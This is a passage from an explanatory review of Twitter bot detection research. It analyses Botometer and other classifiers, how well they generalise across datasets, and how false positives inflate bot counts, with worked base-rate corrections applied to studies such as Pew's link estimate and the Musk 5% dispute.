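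The comparison with Botometer is less impressive than it looks from the two values of 0.99. The team hid the verified status from the classifier, but self-declared bots and verified people are still among the easiest accounts to tell apart. The team had identified the midterm bots from suspicious links between when accounts were created and when they tweeted. Five of the classifier's 20 features are rates that use the same creation dates, which may have helped it detect those bots. People had judged a mixture of accounts by hand for gilani-17 and cresci-rtbust. The new classifier matched Botometer on one of these datasets and did clearly worse on the other.

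These four test sets were also used in choosing the winner. With 247 candidates, some will do well on a particular test partly by luck, and the selection favours those. A fair estimate of the winner's performance would need a fifth dataset that was not used in the selection.

The classifier's best F1 fell from 0.94 in cross-validation to 0.77 on four datasets outside its training data. Its precision on those datasets was 0.88 and its recall was 0.68, so it missed about a third of the bots. The 0.77 is a best case, because the team chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on those same accounts. That threshold was 0.32, compared with 0.48 in cross-validation, and a user with no labelled accounts from the new setting wouldn't know to lower it.

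Forests trained on gilani-17 and cresci-rtbust themselves had cross-validated AUCs of 0.84 and 0.87, far above the winner's 0.68 and 0.60. The 20 features therefore contain much information about those accounts that no classifier trained on a combination of the older datasets had learned to use.

### How much a profile can reveal

In *A comparative study of Bot Detection techniques methods*, an outside group, Antenore, Camacho-Rodríguez and Panizzi (2021), repeated the experiment with more algorithms and two more test sets. They used 19 of the 20 features because Twitter no longer supplied the one about background images. They added up the ranks instead of multiplying them and made the final choice by hand. Their best profile-only classifier used four of the five datasets that Yang's team had selected.

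They also tried a version of digital DNA that needs no comparison between accounts. A standard compression program shortens an account's string of tweets, replies and retweets. If the account keeps repeating the same sequence, the string shrinks a lot. The classifier's features are the string's original length, its compressed length and the ratio between them.

| Test set (AUC) | Profile only | Botometer version 3 | Compressed DNA |
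|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared bots and verified humans | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Politicians and bots | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Midterm elections | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| gilani-17 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| cresci-rtbust | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| cresci-stock (accounts that tweet about shares) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The profile-only classifier again did well on the easy sets and badly on the hand-labelled ones. At the threshold Antenore and her colleagues chose, it found 17% of the bots in gilani-17 and 13% of those in cresci-rtbust. It also did worse than Botometer on gilani-17, where it had previously been slightly ahead.

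Yang's team had left cresci-stock out of its experiment, arguing that methods that examine one account at a time could not detect coordinated bots like these. Compressed DNA achieved an AUC of 0.92 on the dataset with three numbers computed from each account separately. The test was favourable to this method, because the dataset's creators had labelled its bots by looking for similar timelines. But the result shows that coordination can leave traces in a single account, if the features record the order of its actions. Compressed DNA loses the speed advantage, because it needs up to 3,200 tweets per account.

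*Exploring social bots* compared the two sources of features directly. The researchers gathered about a hundred previously proposed features, added 19 of their own (including the colours people choose for their profiles), and measured accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation.

| Features used | cresci-2015 | cresci-2017 | TwiBot-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 98.8% | 99.1% | 76.8% |
| Tweets only | 98.7% | 94.1% | 68.3% |
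| Both | 99.6% | 99.4% | 85.4% |

Adding the tweets to the profile improved accuracy by less than one percentage point on the two older datasets, but by almost nine on TwiBot-20, a more varied collection from 2020. In tests on the older data alone, the profile would have seemed nearly sufficient.

The study has no cross-dataset test, which makes its finding about account age hard to interpret. Age ranked among the most useful features, and the researchers attributed this to Twitter having fewer bots in its early years. Yang's team had removed age because they considered it an artefact of when the data were collected. Both explanations could be partly right, but age would improve cross-validation results in either case.

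### Different bots, different features

The second attempt went back to using more than a thousand features. In *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020) started from a pattern in the errors. They trained random forests on each of four datasets and tested them on the others. Humans usually got low bot scores whichever dataset they came from. Bots got high scores if they came from the training dataset but often got low ones if they came from another, so recall suffered more than precision.

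The team's explanation was that people are fairly alike, while each kind of bot is unusual in its own way. It trained decision trees on the three kinds of bot in cresci-2017 and listed the features that helped most:

| Rank | Traditional spambots | Social spambots | Fake followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Variation in how often adjectives appear | Entropy of emotional arousal in tweets | Highest ratio of friends to followers |
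| 2 | Mean number of followers | Mean number of friends | Variation in the gaps between tweets |
| 3 | Entropy of the words in tweets | Mean frequency of adjectives | Mean number of followers |

Traditional spambots advertise products, and advertisements use many adjectives. Fake followers hardly tweet, so there is almost no text from which to calculate a feature based on adjectives. However, they follow many accounts and attract few followers. A decision tree trained on 900 spambots and 100 fake followers would gain most by splitting on the features that identify spambots. Fake followers would affect only the later splits, if any.

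The team thought sentiment helped to identify social spambots because these bots supported or attacked political candidates. That doesn't fit the dataset very well, since only about a fifth of its social spambots were the Rome retweeters and most of the rest promoted a phone app. The paper also says the trees separated each kind of bot "from the others", which seems to mean the other bots, so the features in the table may not distinguish bots from people.

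To show this more directly, the team took the two most informative features in the honeypot data and drew the straight line that best separated bots from humans. The line worked well on those accounts but failed on the ones Varol's volunteers had labelled.

### The maximum rule

The new design, an ensemble of specialised classifiers, keeps the old Botometer forest and adds a forest for each kind of bot. The experiments used six kinds: simple bots from the honeypots, spammers, fake followers, self-declared bots, political bots and all other bots. Each specialised forest trains on one kind of bot and an equal number of humans drawn from all the datasets. The team mostly formed the classes from whole datasets or parts of them, a practice Hays and colleagues later objected to.

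Let s₀ be the old forest's score and s₁ to sₙ the scores from the specialised forests. The program turns s₀ around, so that a high value means "human", and picks the largest number:

s′₀ = 1 − s₀, and s′ᵢ = sᵢ for i = 1, …, n

winner = the i for which s′ᵢ is largest

Suppose an account has a general bot score of 0.30. The political forest gives it 0.82, and every other specialised forest gives it less than 0.40. Its score for "human" is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. Because 0.82 is the highest of these scores, the account is classified as a political bot, with a score of 0.82 before any calibration. Version 3 would have used only the general score of 0.30 and treated the account as human.

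If the political score were 0.65 instead, the human score of 0.70 would be higher, and the account would keep its general score of 0.30. So when the political score rises from 0.69 to 0.71, the final score jumps from 0.30 to 0.71. The rule pushes scores towards the ends of the scale, so the verdicts may look more decisive than the evidence is.

The rule should raise recall, because a bot needs to resemble only one known kind. It also gives the program more chances to flag a human. If each of six forests wrongly gave a high score to 4% of people, and their mistakes were independent, 22% of people would get at least one high score. But the forests use the same features and would often make the same mistakes, so the increase should be smaller.

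### Results on other datasets

In cross-validation, the ensemble did no better than version 3, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.97. The team then compared the two on six test datasets and on a combined set that included each account only once.

| Measure | Average of six sets: version 3 | Average of six sets: ensemble | Combined set: version 3 | Combined set: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 42% | 84% | 77% | 86% |
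| Precision | 52% | 64% | 70% | 70% |
| F1 | 47% | 73% | 73% | 77% |

The paper's summary reports a 56% improvement in average F1, which is the relative increase from 47% to 73%. On the combined set, the relative increase was 5%.

The two results differ so much because they weight the accounts differently. The average counts every dataset equally, although one has 27 bots and cresci-stock has 7,102. In the combined set, cresci-stock supplies about three-quarters of the bots, and version 3 already found most of those, so the ensemble had less room to improve. Neither figure is right for Twitter as a whole, since nobody knows which mixture of bots would represent it. The average is better evidence of how the ensemble performs across varied sources, but the selection of sources also weakens that evidence.

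Three of the six sets came from Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser's audit of version 3, and they overlap. The sets kaiser-1 and kaiser-3 contain the same 875 bots, and kaiser-2 and kaiser-3 share human accounts. The average therefore counts some accounts twice.

Kaiser-1 and kaiser-3 also include self-declared bots that were in the ensemble's training data, so they don't provide a true cross-dataset test. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated the test after removing those bots from training. The ensemble still beat version 3, with an F1 of 0.84 on kaiser-1 and 0.80 on kaiser-3.

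The new design may not have produced all of the gain. The paper reports just over 67,000 training accounts for version 3, which matches the eight older datasets. The ensemble was apparently also trained on self-declared bots and some newly labelled political ones. Isolating the effect of the design would require training both classifiers on the same accounts.

The combined set, which has 9,432 bots and 8,862 humans, also allows an estimate of the false positive rate. With a recall of 77% and a precision of 70%, version 3 must have caught about 7,260 bots and flagged about 3,110 humans, or 35% of them. The ensemble caught about 8,110 bots and flagged about 3,480 humans, or 39%. Precision stayed the same only because correct detections and false positives rose in proportion. On a site where bots are much rarer, the same error rates would mean that most flagged accounts were human. Some of the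 flagged "humans" in the combined set may be mislabelled bots, but probably not enough to make the rate acceptable for judging individual people.

The team also compared the ensemble with tweetbotornot2, an independent program with just over a hundred features. The ensemble had an equal or better F1 on all but the three audit sets, and a higher AUC on the combined set. Tweetbotornot2 uses verified status, which helped it on the audit sets because most of the politicians in them were verified. The choice of examples can easily favour a method or count against it, and Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues themselves warned that "it is easy to cherry-pick examples that make any given method look bad".

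### Labels that go out of date

In the training data, 332 accounts labelled human had low scores from version 3 and high scores from the ensemble. Three-quarters were from the honeypot study, whose labels dated from 2010. The team looked at 50 of the 332 and concluded that most were no longer accurately labelled. Some had been inactive for years, some now spread spam, and outside apps controlled others.

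The team saw this as a sign that the ensemble can find errors in its own training data. That may be true for the spam accounts. But a person who stopped using Twitter in 2012 hasn't become a bot, so inactivity is a poor reason to reject the label. The team also inspected only accounts that the ensemble had flagged. Many of the other old "human" accounts might also have been dormant or hijacked if the team had sampled them at random, which would mean the ensemble had no special ability to find such accounts.

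The check is better evidence that old labels become outdated. *False Information, Bots and Malicious Campaigns* (2023) explains that Twitter's rules allowed researchers to share only account numbers and labels. Anyone reusing a dataset therefore had to download the accounts again. The features then described an account as it was in 2020, but the label dated from 2010. If a spammer had taken over a person's account in 2015, for example, the classifier would learn to treat the spammer's tweets as human behaviour.

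Many accounts had also disappeared by the time Antenore and her colleagues rebuilt the datasets:

| Bots in | Available to Yang's team | Available to Antenore's team |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm elections | 42,446 | 37 |
| Scam-link accounts | 17,882 | 1,899 |
| Political bots | 62 | 13 |
| Bought followers | 1,087 | 731 |
| cresci-2017 | 7,049 | 5,925 |
| Honeypots | 15,483 | 14,619 |

These losses aren't random. Yang's team noted that Twitter had suspended most of the midterm bots after the elections, so the 37 left were bots Twitter had missed or tolerated. They are also too few for a useful test. The profile-only classifier found 29 of them and wrongly flagged about 265 of the 7,416 humans, so its precision was 10% despite an AUC of 0.96.

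The honeypot accounts had once been BotOrNot's only training data, but Sayyadiharikandeh's team removed them from the data for version 4. Yang's selection procedure, a different method, had also rejected them, without anyone inspecting any labels.

### Teaching the ensemble a new kind of bot

The ensemble's developers can add a forest for a new kind of bot without changing the others. To test this, the team held back the accounts that Varol's volunteers had labelled, then returned up to 800 of them to the training data, 50 at a time. The team had to retrain version 3's whole forest after each addition, but for the ensemble they trained one new forest on the returned accounts. The ensemble's F1 on the rest of the held-back accounts rose much faster than version 3's.

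Fifty new accounts make up less than 0.1% of version 3's training data, so they have almost no influence on how its trees split, but in the new forest they are the only examples of their kind of bot. Echeverría and colleagues had found that a few dozen examples were often enough, but they had limited every class to 500 accounts. The same few dozen would have made much less difference in a training set dominated by older bots.

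The volunteers' accounts, though, are a mixture of bots that people identified by eye, not a botnet. As in Echeverría's test, someone has to find and label the first examples before the ensemble can learn from them.

### The versions that users received

For the public release, the team added most of the test accounts to the training data. The shares-related accounts became a "financial" class, and accounts from gilani-17, cresci-rtbust and the audit sets went into the class for other bots. This was sensible for a public service, which should be trained on every available example, but it means that the results on the six test sets come from an experimental model, not the released one. The published AUC for the released version is 0.99, from cross-validation.

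CNetS's *Botometer V4* (2020), the announcement by the Indiana University centre that ran the service, describes two changes visible to users. Scores for six kinds of bot replaced scores for six families of features, so a user could see which known bots an account most resembled. The complete automation probability now described all accounts with a given score or higher, instead of accounts with exactly that score. Anyone who had chosen a cut-off under version 3 would have had to choose a new one, and *Botometer 101* (2022) warns that results from different versions are usually not comparable.

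The same announcement introduced BotometerLite, the profile-only classifier, which could score 100 accounts in one request. CNetS left users to choose between the two services. BotometerLite was the only realistic choice for millions of accounts or for old tweets, but the tests on hand-labelled datasets suggest that its users would have missed many bots whose profiles didn't look suspicious.

In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 13 datasets and tested them on two newer ones, TwiBot-20 and Fox-2023. Fox-2023 contains bots that use language models. A random forest using only profile data had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for bots and the F1 for humans) of 0.60 on TwiBot-20 and 0.23 on Fox-2023, which is lower than labelling each account by coin toss would have scored.

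Their own method fine-tunes a small language model on a written description of each profile. During training, a second program is trained to predict which dataset an account came from, while the model is trained to represent accounts in a way that makes this prediction fail. This is meant to remove the effects of how each dataset was collected, which Yang's team had tried to do by dropping whole datasets. With profile data alone, the method reached 0.77 on TwiBot-20 and 0.87 on Fox-2023.

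Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data gave 0.74 and 0.35. The new training did much better on Fox-2023, but the 0.35 is an average of runs that varied widely. In a separate test that also used summaries of the accounts' tweets, removing the new parts of the training lowered the Fox-2023 result only from 0.94 to 0.89. So it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from hiding the datasets' origins.

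Yang and colleagues, who developed Botometer, wrote in their chapter for researchers that the best way to get high accuracy on unfamiliar accounts is still to label some bots and humans from the setting under study and train a classifier on them. They did not regard either of their 2020 models as a replacement for new labels. The labelled accounts would also let researchers choose a threshold and measure how many real people it flags. Many projects can't do that much labelling. If bots make up 5% of a random sample, someone has to judge about 2,000 accounts to find 100 bots.

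## Outside tests of Botometer: changing scores, false positives and bot counts

Many researchers skipped the labelling that Botometer's developers recommended. They sent the service a list of accounts, picked a threshold, and reported every account that scored above it as a bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, counted 918 Google Scholar results for the tool's two names by July 2020. They cite published thresholds ranging from 0.43 to 0.76.

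### Three months of daily scores

From March to June 2019, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser used a script to collect Botometer scores for the same accounts every night. This gave them about 375,000 scores for 4,134 accounts, all from version 3. They wanted accounts that a person could classify easily, so they chose 516 members of the German parliament, 502 members of the US Congress, 928 bots that mostly described themselves as bots and tweeted in English, and 27 German-language bots. Varol's volunteers had labelled the other 2,161 accounts, which were already in Botometer's training data.

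The main comparison used each account's average score over the three months, based on the version of the score that ignores language. The AUC was 0.85 for all accounts together and 0.93 for US politicians against English-language bots, but only 0.77 for German politicians against the same bots.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser saw this as evidence that Botometer works less well outside English. But both tests used the same bots, so the gap comes entirely from the politicians, and the score uses no language features. Activity probably explains part of the gap, since most of the politicians Botometer wrongly flagged had hardly been tweeting. Training data may explain more. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer flagged 47% of Congress members in April 2018 and 0.4% in May 2019, and they suspected that the developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans, though a new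 version of Botometer had also come out between those dates.

The evidence of a language problem is better for Botometer's English score, which uses the text of tweets. When used to distinguish German politicians from German bots, it had an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.76 for the language-independent score. Neither figure is precise, because the test included only 27 German bots.

To see what a typical study would get, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, the upper estimate of Varol and colleagues. They then applied two published thresholds, a score of 0.76 and a complete automation probability (Botometer's estimate of the chance that an account is a bot) of 0.25. The last column below follows from their figures.

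| Accounts | Threshold | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Score 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.20 | about 2% |
| German politicians and English-language bots | Score 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.10 | about 6% |
| All | Probability 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.29 | about 4% |
| German politicians and English-language bots | Probability 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.18 | about 7% |

At the stricter score, Botometer missed 80% of the bots, and 41% of the accounts it flagged were still human. There were almost six humans for every bot, so even a small false positive rate made humans a large share of the flagged accounts.

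The scores also moved. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser counted the accounts that were above a threshold on at least one day and below it on at least one other:

| Group | Crossed score 0.76 | Crossed probability 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| English-language bots | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| German-language bots | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| Bots labelled by Varol's volunteers | 13.9% | 17.7% |
| German politicians | 7.4% | 10.7% |
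| Humans labelled by Varol's volunteers | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| US politicians | 0.6% | 1.0% |

Altogether, about 440 accounts (11%) crossed the 0.76 threshold. One unusual day in three months was enough to include an account in this count, so the 11% doesn't show how many accounts two studies run a day apart would classify differently. Crossings in opposite directions partly cancel out in the total number of bots, but a researcher who checked the same accounts a few weeks later would still have flagged a somewhat different set.

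Scores change because Botometer reads only an account's latest 200 tweets and recent tweets that mention it. *Botometer 101*, a guide for researchers written by three people who worked on Botometer, plots the score of an account that posted about 16 tweets a week. The score rose and fell over the 14 months shown, even though 200 tweets cover about 12 weeks at that rate. This may be because other people mentioned the account often, and their tweets changed faster than its own.

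### Different methods, different bots

A second detector may not be a reliable check on a Botometer score, because detection methods can disagree about which accounts are bots. In *Bot, or not?*, Martini, Samula and colleagues (2021) used three methods common in the social sciences to look for bots in five political debates. Torusdağ, Kutlu and Selçuk (2022), in *Evaluation of social bot detection models*, report that the three methods identified very different accounts as bots. They also ran a larger comparison, with four detectors and 20 public datasets.

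Two of the four detectors, one by Efthimion and colleagues and the other by Kudugunta and Ferrara, use only profile data. Torusdağ and colleagues first tested both on a held-out 20% of the accounts in the datasets from the detectors' original papers. They then trained both detectors on the older datasets and tested them on new ones.

| Test accounts | Accuracy, Efthimion | Accuracy, Kudugunta |
|---|---|---|
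| Held back from the original datasets | 0.92–0.96 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Celebrities and scam-link bots | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Verified users, bought followers and political bots | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| cresci-stock | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| gilani-17 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Self-declared bots and accounts reported by Botometer users | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| cresci-rtbust | 0.56 | 0.46 |

The detector that performed best on familiar data performed worst on unfamiliar data, with an accuracy of 0.24. Reversing all its classifications would have raised that accuracy to 0.76.

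Torusdağ's team also trained each detector twice, on different datasets, and tested both versions on the same 517 accounts. The Kudugunta detector classified 356 accounts correctly both times and 60 incorrectly both times. Its classification of the other 101, about a fifth, changed with the training data. The Efthimion detector was right both times on 190 accounts and wrong both times on 48, and its classification of the other 279 (54%) changed. (The paper prints 289 and 48%, which don't fit its other numbers.) The Efthimion detector's features had only 80 different combinations of values across the 517 accounts, so it couldn't tell many of them apart.

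The third detector was Digital DNA, which looks for shared sequences of actions. Its F1 was 0.95 on the Rome and Amazon bots, as its inventors had reported. When Torusdağ and colleagues added the Talnts promoters, F1 fell to 0.31. This may be because the program looks for a single group with a long sequence in common, and the accounts now came from a mixture of botnets. The result counts against the expectation that group methods generalise where feature-based ones don't.

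Botometer was the fourth detector, and Torusdağ and colleagues judged it the best, with the highest AUC in 30 of 42 pairs of training and test data. But they couldn't run it themselves because it scores only accounts that still exist, so they copied its results from the developers' papers. At least one dataset they used for the other detectors had a different number of accounts from the developers' copy.

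### People on the bot lists

Gallwitz and Kreil went further than testing Botometer on known accounts. They checked the accounts that researchers had counted as bots in real studies.

In May 2019, in a test on the accounts of known people, Botometer flagged as bots 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of the staff of dpa, a German news agency. It also classed as human 60.7% of the bots listed on Botwiki, a directory of openly automated accounts. *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, an earlier article by the same pair in Tagesspiegel Background, reported that Botometer flagged 60 of 515 members of the German parliament.

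Gallwitz and Kreil first examined a study in which Tobias Keller and Ulrike Klinger had reported that bots made up 9.9% of the Twitter followers of German parties during the 2017 election. Keller and Klinger didn't publish a list of bots, so Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the procedure in May 2019 with the same threshold of 0.76. Botometer flagged 270,572 of 521,991 followers, or 51.8%. Gallwitz and Kreil sorted the flagged accounts by score, took every 2,500th, and inspected those 109 accounts by hand, looking at posting times, the software used to tweet, and conversations with other users.

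Gallwitz and Kreil found no bots among the 109 accounts. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, including the account of a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017. The researchers could reproduce this misclassification, since any new account with a single tweet got a Botometer score near the maximum. Other accounts belonged to people who had stopped tweeting years earlier or had shared a score from a phone game.

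This is strong evidence that the 51.8% figure was badly wrong, but weaker evidence about the original 9.9%. The software changed in the less than two years between the two results, and the procedure probably flagged different sorts of accounts each time. Gallwitz and Kreil still concluded that the best guess for the number of bots in the original study was zero. Even for their own list, finding no bots among 109 accounts is compatible with a true share of up to about 2.7%, or some 7,000 accounts.

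Their second case avoids this problem because Adam Dunn and colleagues gave them the actual list of accounts from a study of vaccine tweets. Botometer had scored 5,124,906 accounts, and 197,971 of them (3.9%) were above 0.5. Gallwitz and Kreil selected 132 of these at regular intervals, but 11 no longer existed. They judged that 116 of the remaining 121 were run by people and showed no sign of automation. These people included a paediatrician in California and a former director at the World Health Organization. At least two others had retweeted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick golden retriever, which was in the study because it contained the word "vaccinations".

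The other five used some automation. One posted job openings in science, and another retweeted everything with the hashtag #GreenEnergy. None spread criticism of vaccines. If all 11 missing accounts had also been bots, 88% of the sample would still have been human. Dunn's team had concluded that bots played a limited role in spreading vaccine-critical posts, and removing the false positives would strengthen that conclusion.

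Gallwitz and Kreil also cite two studies whose authors had checked Botometer's verdicts themselves:

| Accounts | Flagged accounts checked | Judged to be bots |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 109 | 0 |
| People tweeting about vaccines, 2017–2019 | 121 | 5 |
| People tweeting about masks | 29 | 0 |
| People tweeting about COVID-19 vaccines | 68 | 1 |

Gallwitz and Kreil concluded from these results that "the field of social bot research is fundamentally flawed", and added that they had yet to see a credible example of a malicious social bot. The automated accounts that retweeted the candidate in Rome are hard to reconcile with that claim.

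### The replies

Botometer's developers, Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues, suggested that some of the German politicians' accounts might really be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then checked all 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76 and found automation in only one case, a politician whose Facebook posts automatically appeared on Twitter.

*Botometer 101* accuses unnamed critics of cherry-picking small sets of accounts with many false positives. Cresci and colleagues criticise Gallwitz and Kreil by name. They argue that staff often manage the accounts of public figures, so a high error rate on such accounts doesn't tell us the rate among ordinary users. They also object that Gallwitz and Kreil judged the whole field of bot detection by testing one detector, and labelled automatic news feeds and cross-posted tweets as human although Botometer's definition covers any partial automation.

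The last objection is right, and the first is fair for the Nobel laureates. Neither explains the results for the vaccine list, which came from a study of ordinary Twitter users and where 116 of 121 accounts showed no automation. The definition of a bot matters a little more for the party followers. Gallwitz and Kreil mention eight of these accounts that had cross-posted or tweeted through a game. If all eight were bots, the share of bots would rise from zero to 7%.

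Cresci and colleagues also argue that others have later confirmed findings from bot research. They cite studies of cryptocurrency manipulation (2020) and financial campaigns on Twitter (2022), and say both are consistent with the malicious accounts that platforms independently removed. In other cases, the research prompted the removals. They add that the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned investors about manipulation on social media in 2014, after early work on bots.

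These examples show that researchers can find real campaigns, which refutes the claim that all the research is useless. They don't measure how often a detector is wrong, because a list that was 90% wrong could still overlap with a later removal. Cresci and colleagues don't give counts of how many flagged accounts the platforms removed or left alone. A platform may also remove an account for spam or manipulation that people carried out by hand.

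*Botometer 101* recommends much of what the critics had asked for. It advises researchers to score accounts soon after collecting the tweets, label a batch by hand, and use those labels to decide whether Botometer suits their data and which threshold works best. If they can't label any accounts, it advises repeating the analysis at several thresholds. It also warns against using a score to call an opponent a bot.

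In the guide's worked example, the choice of threshold changed which topic had the largest share of tweets from likely bots. The example used 2,000 tweets about each of two cryptocurrencies, Shiba Inu and Floki, and 2,000 about Apple shares. At a threshold of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the tweets about each cryptocurrency than of those about Apple, but at 0.7 Apple had the largest share. Many accounts tweeting about cryptocurrency scored around 0.6, so they no longer counted as likely bots at the stricter threshold.

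To avoid this problem, the guide recommends comparing whole distributions of scores. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had advised against this because their all-human groups had visibly different distributions. A debate that attracts many newcomers, for example, might look more automated than one among regular users. The guide does say the comparison needs a suitable baseline, but a researcher can't be sure a baseline is suitable without checking some of the accounts.

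### Why rare bots spoil a list

*Botometer 101* also wrongly says that if 10% of the accounts above a threshold are human, the threshold has "a false positive rate of 10%". That figure is one minus the precision, which can differ greatly from the false positive rate when bots are rare.

Suppose 50,000 of a million accounts, or 5%, are bots, and a classifier has a recall of 0.89 and a false positive rate of 0.15, the rates that Varol and colleagues measured on their hand-labelled accounts. It would flag 44,500 of the bots and 142,500 of the 950,000 humans, so only 24% of the 187,000 flagged accounts would be bots.

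Varol's team spread its labelled sample evenly over the range of scores, so the 0.15 overstates the false positives among ordinary users. With the same recall and fewer false positives, the million accounts would look like this:

| False positive rate | Humans flagged | Bots flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 142,500 | 44,500 | 24% |
| 5% | 47,500 | 44,500 | 48% |
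| 1% | 9,500 | 44,500 | 82% |

The vaccine study fits this arithmetic. If 116 of every 121 flagged accounts were human, Botometer wrongly flagged about 190,000 people, or 3.7% of the five million accounts. A classifier that correctly identifies 96% of humans will still flag almost only humans if there are hardly any bots to find, so Gallwitz and Kreil's finding doesn't require one that "fails miserably", as they put it. The people flagged are still mislabelled, though, and the list is still of little use for studying bots.

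### Correcting a count

Someone who only wants to know how common bots are can allow for these errors. Let π be the true share of bots, r the recall, f the false positive rate and q the share of accounts flagged. The flagged accounts consist of detected bots and misclassified humans:

q = rπ + f(1 − π)

Subtracting f from both sides gives q − f = (r − f)π, so

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the example, q is 0.187, and the formula gives (0.187 − 0.15) / (0.89 − 0.15) = 0.037 / 0.74 = 0.05, which is the true share. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

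The formula partly avoids the circularity that Gallwitz and Kreil saw in choosing a threshold. It works with any threshold, provided that the classifier flags bots more often than humans and the researcher knows both rates. But the rates have to be measured on accounts like those under study. Applying Varol's rates to the estimate that 9% of active English-language accounts were bots gives (0.09 − 0.15) / 0.74, or −8%. The share of bots can't be negative, so the false positive rate among those accounts must have been well below 15%.

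When bots are rare, a small error in f causes a large relative error in the estimated share of bots. In the example, the true share is 5%. If the real false positive rate were 12%, the classifier would flag 15.9% of accounts, and a researcher who still assumed 15% would calculate that 1.1% were bots. If the real rate were 18%, the researcher would calculate 8.9%.

Gallwitz and Kreil checked only the flagged accounts, which measures precision but can't give the total number of bots. Their sample implies that about 8,200 accounts on the vaccine list were automated. Nobody checked the 4.9 million accounts below the threshold. If 1% of those were bots, that would be 49,000 more, about six times as many as on the list.

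### Pew and the two-thirds of links

One of the best-known bot counts comes from the Pew Research Center. *Bots in the Twittersphere* (Wojcik, Messing and colleagues, 2018) examined about 1.2 million English-language tweets from the summer of 2017 that linked to 2,315 popular websites, and reported that suspected bots had posted 66% of the links.

That figure is a share of links, and the share of accounts could be much smaller. If ten suspected bots post 18 links each and 90 other accounts post one each, the suspected bots are a tenth of the accounts but post two-thirds of the links. Pew's data showed a similar imbalance, with the 500 most active suspected bots posting 22% of the links to news sites and the 500 most active humans posting 6%.

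Wojcik's team counted an account as a suspected bot if Botometer scored it above about 0.43. A chart from Pew Research Center shows that this threshold gave the highest accuracy on 206 accounts that an outside party had labelled. So the team validated its threshold, as *Botometer 101* later recommended, though on a small sample. The team also looked for accounts that described themselves as automated. According to Pew's methodology, only 636 of the 140,545 accounts had a word such as "bot" in their profile, and some of those weren't automated.

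If Varol's rates applied directly to links, the corrected figure would be (0.66 − 0.15) / 0.74, or 69%. It goes up because, with so many bots, the links from undetected bots outnumber those from wrongly flagged people. But in this calculation f has to be the share of *human-posted links* that come from wrongly flagged people, and Varol and colleagues had found that their classifier tended to flag unusually active people and organisations. Suppose it flags 15 of every 100 humans, the other 85 post one link each, and recall stays at 0.89:

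| Links posted by each flagged human | Share of human-posted links from flagged humans | Corrected share of links from bots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 69% |
| 5 | 47% | 45% |
| 10 | 64% | 9% |

The numbers are invented, and the last row is probably too extreme, since a classifier should catch more than 89% of the links from very active bots. But the 66% could be roughly right or far too high, depending on how much the wrongly flagged people tweeted. Wojcik and colleagues warned that some accounts would be misclassified, and quoted an accuracy of about 86% for Botometer. Accuracy per account doesn't show whether the 66% is right, because misclassifying one busy account affects hundreds of links.

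Even if the figure is right, the activity it measures is fairly ordinary. News feeds count as bots, and Wojcik and colleagues give the example of an account that announces new films on Netflix. Suspected bots posted 90% of the links to adult sites, 76% of those to sports sites and 57% of those to news sites with political content. They posted 41% of the links to political sites with a mainly liberal audience and 44% of the links to those with a mainly conservative audience. The team didn't try to find out which bots were malicious or how many people saw their links.

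### Musk, Twitter and the 5%

In April 2022 Elon Musk offered to buy Twitter. He later put the deal on hold over the number of spam and fake accounts, and in July announced that he was ending it, but he completed the purchase that October. Twitter estimated that such accounts made up less than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users". It averaged 237.8 million of these users a day in spring 2022, so 5% would be about 12 million accounts. Varol points out that Twitter warned in its own filing that the real number could be higher.

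Varol and colleagues' estimate of 9% to 15% refers to a different population from Twitter's figure, so it does not necessarily support Musk. Twitter counted everyone who logged in and used the site on a given day, including people who only read. Varol's team counted accounts that tweeted about once a day or more. For example, 1,000 daily users might include 200 who tweet that often, 26 of them bots, and 800 others, 14 of them bots. Bots would then make up 13% of the frequent tweeters but 4% of all daily users, and both Twitter's figure and the academic one would be correct.

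They also count different things. Twitter was looking for false or spam accounts, a category that includes fake accounts a person runs by hand but excludes a weather bot that follows the rules. Varol adds that a daily count leaves out dormant accounts, which an operator can sell or reactivate for a later campaign.

Running Botometer on a random sample of daily users wouldn't have settled the dispute either. When about 5% of accounts are bots, each percentage point of error in the assumed false positive rate moves the corrected estimate by more than a point. An outsider would need to know the false positive rate to within about four points to tell whether 5% or 10% of accounts were bots. In the studies with hand-checked accounts, Botometer flagged as bots roughly 4% of the people tweeting about vaccines before the pandemic, 6% of those tweeting about masks, and 10% of those tweeting about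 COVID-19 vaccines. These rates differ by up to about six points, which is more than the four-point margin, though the researchers didn't all use the same threshold.

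## What the benchmark datasets measure: Hays and colleagues (2023), the reply, and TwiBot-22

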